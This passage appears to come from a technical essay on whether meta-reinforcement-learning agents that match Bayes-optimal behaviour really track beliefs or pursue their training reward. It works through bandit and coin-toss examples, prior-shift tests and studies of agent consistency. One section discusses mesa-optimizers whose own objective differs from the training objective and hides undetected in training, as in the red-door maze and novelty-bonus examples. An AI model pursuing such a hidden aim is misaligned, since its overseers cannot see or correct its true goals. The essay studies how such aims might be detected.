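Training episodes could begin with either zero or two free results from B, followed by four pulls, so that both situations are familiar to the agent. The edit must leave the encoded number of remaining pulls unchanged, because that number also affects the best action. As a control, the researchers could write in the same two results in the opposite order. This changes the history but not the belief, so the agent's action should stay the same. A random edit of equal size would show whether any disturbance of the network has the same effect.

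## What a match implies for new tasks and for the agent's aims

A match with the Bayes-optimal policy describes an agent's behaviour on the tested tasks. The match alone does not show that the agent tracks its uncertainty about the task or that it pursues the reward used in training, though researchers often conclude both. This is because different mechanisms can produce the same choices after every training history but different choices on new tasks.

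### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Suppose an agent predicts coin tosses in episodes of 20, with a uniform prior on the coin's probability of heads. It could always predict optimally by looking up a stored answer for each sequence of tosses, by remembering the whole sequence and counting the heads before each prediction, or by keeping only the counts of heads and tails and updating a belief. All three methods would give identical predictions.

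The size of the network can rule out some mechanisms. The agent has to make predictions after about a million different sequences, and the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on such tasks had fewer than 10,000 weights, far too few to store a separate answer for each sequence. But only 210 pairs of counts can occur before a prediction, and a network of that size could easily store a table of 210 answers. Such a network would track a sufficient statistic, but it would have no separate prior or updating rule to apply to new tasks.

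Even if the network does update a belief, its predictions may not reveal which one. Suppose the episodes last only three tosses. One agent has a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads, μ, and another assumes that μ is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789. The averages of μ, μ² and μ³ are the same under both priors, so the two agents make identical predictions throughout the episode. Their predictions would first differ on a fourth toss. After three heads, the first agent would predict heads with probability 0.800 and the second with 0.778.

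### Bayes-optimal for which prior?

A weaker claim is that the agent is Bayes-optimal for some prior, not necessarily the one used in training. This establishes little, because by Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior under certain conditions. A policy is admissible if no other policy has expected regret that is no higher in any task and lower in at least one.

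*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a geometric proof for a finite number of tasks. Each policy becomes a point whose coordinates are its expected regrets in the different tasks. Choosing at random between two policies can give any point on the line between their points, so the set of achievable points is convex. An admissible policy's point lies on the lower boundary of this set, where a flat surface can touch the set from below. The tilt of that surface gives each task a weight of zero or more. The weights form a prior when rescaled to add up to 1, and the policy minimises average regret under that prior.

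For example, suppose an agent has two pulls and can choose between two arms each time. It knows that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.55. The other gives a reward with probability 0.2 or 0.9, but the agent doesn't know which.

| Policy | Regret if the rate is 0.2 | Regret if the rate is 0.9 | Bayes-optimal if the probability of 0.9 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 0 | 0.70 | At most 0.39 |
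| Unknown arm, switching after a failure | 0.42 | 0.035 | Between 0.39 and 0.89 |
| Unknown arm twice | 0.70 | 0 | At least 0.89 |
| Each arm once | 0.35 | 0.35 | Never |

Every policy in the table except pulling each arm once is Bayes-optimal for some prior on these two tasks. An agent that chose the second policy four times in five and the first policy otherwise would have lower regret on both tasks (0.336 and 0.168) than one that pulled each arm once. Pulling the known arm twice is Bayes-optimal for some prior, even though it involves no exploration.

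The claim that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some prior has no content if any prior is allowed. For example, if the prior assigns probability 1 to both arms having a reward probability of 0.55, every policy is Bayes-optimal, including random play. If there are finitely many tasks and the prior gives each one a positive probability, every Bayes-optimal policy is admissible.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews the conditions for the theorem. It holds for a finite number of tasks with finite losses. With infinitely many tasks, the usual versions require the set of tasks to be compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded, and expected losses to vary continuously from task to task. Bernoulli bandits with a fixed number of pulls meet these conditions if one treats a whole policy as a single decision, but Gaussian bandits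 with unbounded means do not. Without compactness, an admissible rule may be a limit of Bayes-optimal rules without being Bayes-optimal itself. The standard example is the sample mean as an estimate of a normal distribution's mean, which is admissible under squared error but Bayes-optimal only in the limit of ever wider priors.

Polson and Zantedeschi add that a rule can be Bayes-optimal for a different prior at each step. An agent might predict heads with probability 0.8 after three heads and 0.7 after four. Each prediction is optimal for some prior, but no single prior over coins produces both, because another head never makes heads less likely on the next toss.

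Their paper also shows that a self-consistent rule can still be dominated by another rule. For example, a rule that predicts the observed frequency of heads has the martingale property under its own predictions. But if the first three flips are heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, so its expected log loss is infinite for any coin that can land either way. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives a rule that dominates it.

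Researchers therefore need to specify the prior before the test. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* discusses a similar complaint in psychology, that Bayesian explanations are often "just-so stories", and quotes the reply that a specific model can be falsified even if a general framework cannot. The claim that an agent is Bayes-optimal for a Beta(1, 1) prior and 20 pulls is specific enough to be falsified.

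### Testing on tasks from a different prior

Suppose researchers train an agent on coins with a Beta(1, 1) prior and test it on coins with a Beta(1, 5) prior, under which heads are usually rare. After three heads in three tosses, an agent that keeps its training prior has the belief Beta(4, 1) and predicts heads on the next toss with probability 0.8. An agent that uses the new prior has the belief Beta(4, 5) and predicts heads with probability of about 0.44.

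| History | Probability of this history under Beta(1, 5) | Prediction with Beta(1, 1) | Prediction with Beta(1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Three failures | 0.625 | 0.200 | 0.111 |
| Three successes | 0.018 | 0.800 | 0.444 |
| 3 successes in 20 tosses | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.154 |

A fair evaluation on the new tasks compares the agent with the policy that is optimal for the training prior. The agent's weights are fixed and nothing in its input indicates that the prior has changed, so it must give the same prediction after the same history. A prediction of 0.8 is what successful training should produce. Comparing the agent with the policy that is optimal for the new prior is still useful, because it shows how much the agent could gain from retraining.

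The two references can give very different scores. In the two-pull problem with a uniform prior on the unknown arm, the optimal policy tries that arm first. If the unknown arm's prior changes to Beta(1, 5), this policy earns 0.673 on average, while pulling the known arm twice earns 1.10. The agent's return gap is zero against the first reference and 0.427 against the second. The same reasoning applies to Kuo and colleagues' Tiger agents, which faced a more reliable clue than in training.

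An agent trained on both priors should be compared with a different reference, because its training prior is a mixture of the two. If each prior supplies half of the training tasks, three successes raise the probability that the coin came from Beta(1, 1) to 0.93, and the optimal prediction for the probability of another success is 0.78.

To distinguish a lookup table from a belief update, a test has to include histories or conditions that training did not cover. Changing the prior is not enough by itself, since a table also gives 0.8 after three successes. One option is to reverse the shift by training on Beta(1, 5) and testing on Beta(1, 1). A run of 19 heads occurs in one episode in 20 under Beta(1, 1) but in only about one in 42,500 under Beta(1, 5). If the agent still predicts 0.8 after such a run, the correct value under its training prior, it has probably learned a general rule.

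### Transfer to new combinations

Psychologists use a more direct test, called Bayesian transfer. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) describe Maloney and Mamassian's argument for it in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*. A learner that stores a separate response for each combination of prior and sensory noise can look just as optimal as one that combines probabilities. But if a new level of noise appears, only the second learner can adjust immediately.

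In Kiryakova and colleagues' first experiment, 26 people estimated the position of a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots. The octopus's position came from either a narrow or a wide distribution, which the participants could learn from feedback. After three of the five blocks, the researchers introduced more widely scattered clouds. For the narrow distribution, an ideal observer would reduce the weight given to the centre of the cloud from about 0.47 at the medium level of scatter to 0.18 at the new level. The participants did not significantly reduce this weight. In a second experiment, participants who knew that the two distributions differed in spread did reduce it, but still relied on the dots much more than an ideal observer would.

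An imperfect result can come from a wrong prior rather than a failure to transfer. Lin, Do and colleagues (*Are we really Bayesian?*, 2024) therefore divided each participant's change in weighting by the change predicted from that participant's own estimated prior and noise. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. In their first data set, two groups averaged 0.59 and 0.46.

The same correction would help with networks. If an agent predicts 0.5 before any tosses and 0.75 after three heads, it behaves as if its prior were Beta(1.5, 1.5). Researchers could then use this prior to predict how the agent will respond to new histories, which would distinguish errors in the prior from errors in updating. To test transfer, they could give the agent the prior and the number of remaining pulls as inputs, train it on some combinations, and test it on others.

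### Evidence on consistency and overconfidence

Recurrent agents often fail badly on tasks outside their training distribution. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) calls a learning method consistent if it would find the optimal solution to any task given unlimited data. The paper tests RL² and VariBAD on new tasks, first with fixed weights and then with further training on each task. A score of 1 means the agent matched the return of an agent trained on the task from scratch, 0 means it did no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it did worse than an untrained network.

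| Agent | Navigation | Navigation with sparse reward | Running at a target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², further training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, further training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. During training, all goals lay in one quarter of the circle. In the sparse version, which gives reward only near the goal, a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left kept following a fixed path to the left when the goal was on the right.

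These results are strong evidence against general adaptability, but they do not show that the agents were not Bayes-optimal for their training prior. That prior assigns zero probability to goals on the right, as with the held-out goals in Dark Room. A Bayes-optimal agent can be inconsistent even on tasks its prior allows. If it abandons an unknown arm after early failures, it may never learn that the arm was better.

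de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, looked for overconfidence in the network's memory. Their method treats the memory as the centre of a Gaussian belief and estimates the belief's width from the network's sensitivity to changes in that memory. They can apply it to a trained network without changing the weights. As evidence accumulates, the entropy of a correct belief should generally fall, and the difference between successive beliefs should approach zero.

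De Vries and colleagues tested the method on a five-armed bandit with 50 pulls and a 5×5 gridworld, using 30 training runs. The estimated entropy of ordinary recurrent agents fell steadily, but the divergence between successive beliefs grew. They concluded that the agents became increasingly confident without settling on a stable belief.

This conclusion warrants caution. Only one of their ways of constructing the Gaussian produced informative results on trained recurrent agents, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian model does not fully fit a network trained without one. In the simplest form of the method, the belief's precision (inverse variance) is a sum of non-negative terms over past steps, so part of the fall in entropy may come from the method. Higher precision also makes the same size of change in the memory count as a larger divergence, and the memory may have to keep changing anyway,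 for example to track how many pulls are left.

A regression experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence, because it measures predictions. Networks trained on up to 50 data points predicted slightly worse when given more than 50. On average, extra data should not hurt a correct Bayesian predictor. This result supports the claim of inconsistency beyond the training horizon but does not establish overconfidence within it.

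### Whether an agent's beliefs are unique

In *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Wei argues that only an agent with the correct model of the data is optimal at sequential prediction, whereas in reinforcement learning different combinations of rewards and beliefs about the world can lead to the same behaviour. The three-toss example shows that prediction also leaves some ambiguity, though less, because even perfect predictions identify the prior only as far as the training horizon allows.

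Wei tried to prove that training with policy gradients nevertheless favours an agent with a belief, but reports that the proof fails. It assumes that the agent averages the policies for the individual tasks, weighted by its belief, much as in Thompson sampling. It then compares this agent with any other policy on a likelihood weighted by expected return, but the difference between the two need not be positive. Wei also notes that the best policy may not be such an average. Thompson sampling, for example, does not choose the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' task.

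Wei's analysis of the gradient is more informative. If neighbouring beliefs become more similar during an episode, the pressure to learn how the environment works is strongest early on and in states with high expected return. This could help explain why networks retain information that affects reward and lose the rest. The analysis plausibly explains how beliefs arise, but it does not show that they are unique.

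### The training objective and the agent's own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective used to train a network from any objective the network has of its own. It calls the first the base objective, which for RL² is expected return over the task prior. The paper counts a network as an optimiser only if it searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

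Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure. A table listing the right action for each of the 8,855 decision states in a 20-pull bandit would play perfectly without any search or objective. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered RL² and similar work by Wang and colleagues the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimizers, because the trained networks seemed to run their own learning procedures. But an agent can learn within an episode without an internal objective, by updating its counts of past outcomes and applying a fixed rule to them.

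If a network does have an objective, good performance in training may not reveal which one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. The two aims lead to different behaviour only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects.

The two-pull problem has a similar ambiguity. An agent that maximises reward and an agent that values novelty both try the unknown arm first, and both repeat it after a success. After a failure, the reward maximiser switches to the known arm, while an agent that values novelty enough tries the unknown arm again. If novelty is worth a fixed bonus for each pull of the unknown arm, the bonus must exceed 0.55 − 0.333, or about 0.217, to change the choice after a failure. A smaller bonus doesn't change any choice in the problem, so training on reward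 cannot remove it.

A small change to the problem can reveal the smaller bonuses. If the known arm pays with probability 0.60, a reward maximiser pulls it twice, but an agent with a bonus above about 0.044 starts with the unknown arm. However, an agent with no bonus but too much optimism about the unknown arm would make the same choice, so an agent's choices alone cannot separate its beliefs from its aims.

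Changing the size of the payouts can distinguish an optimistic agent from one that seeks novelty. If one pull is left and the known arm pays 0.55 on average, an optimist that expects 0.58 from the unknown arm will choose it, and so will an agent that expects 0.50 and adds a novelty bonus of 0.08. If all payouts double, the optimist compares 1.16 with 1.10 and still chooses the unknown arm. The novelty seeker's bonus stays at 0.08, so it compares 1.08 with 1.10 and chooses the known arm. This test requires an agent that has already learned to handle payouts of different sizes.

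Such tests still need a restricted set of candidate aims. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system, even a bottle cap, optimises the objective of doing exactly what it does. A similar problem arises with the prior under which every policy is Bayes-optimal.

### When equivalent behaviour is enough

Many practical questions concern only what an agent will do. Mikulik and colleagues hope their methods could sort different agents into equivalence classes, so that findings about one agent would apply safely to the whole class. On this view, a close match across a broad class of tasks is enough to answer these questions, whether the network stores a table or updates a belief.

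A calculation supports this view for some shifts. The density of Beta(1, 5) is never more than five times that of the uniform distribution. If an agent trained on uniform coins has an average divergence of 0.001 from the optimal predictions for its training prior, its average divergence from those same predictions on Beta(1, 5) coins is at most 0.005. This holds whatever mechanism the agent uses, because the bound depends only on how often each coin occurs. There is no such guarantee for an agent trained on Beta(1, 5) coins and tested on uniform ones, because Beta(1, 5) gives very little probability to coins that nearly always land heads.

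The view therefore works when training covers the new tasks well. Mikulik and colleagues say that the main difficulty in applying their method to more complex agents is generating histories that cover enough of the agent's possible experiences. In the maze example, histories with only red doors, however many there were, would not be enough to predict what the agent does when the doors are blue.
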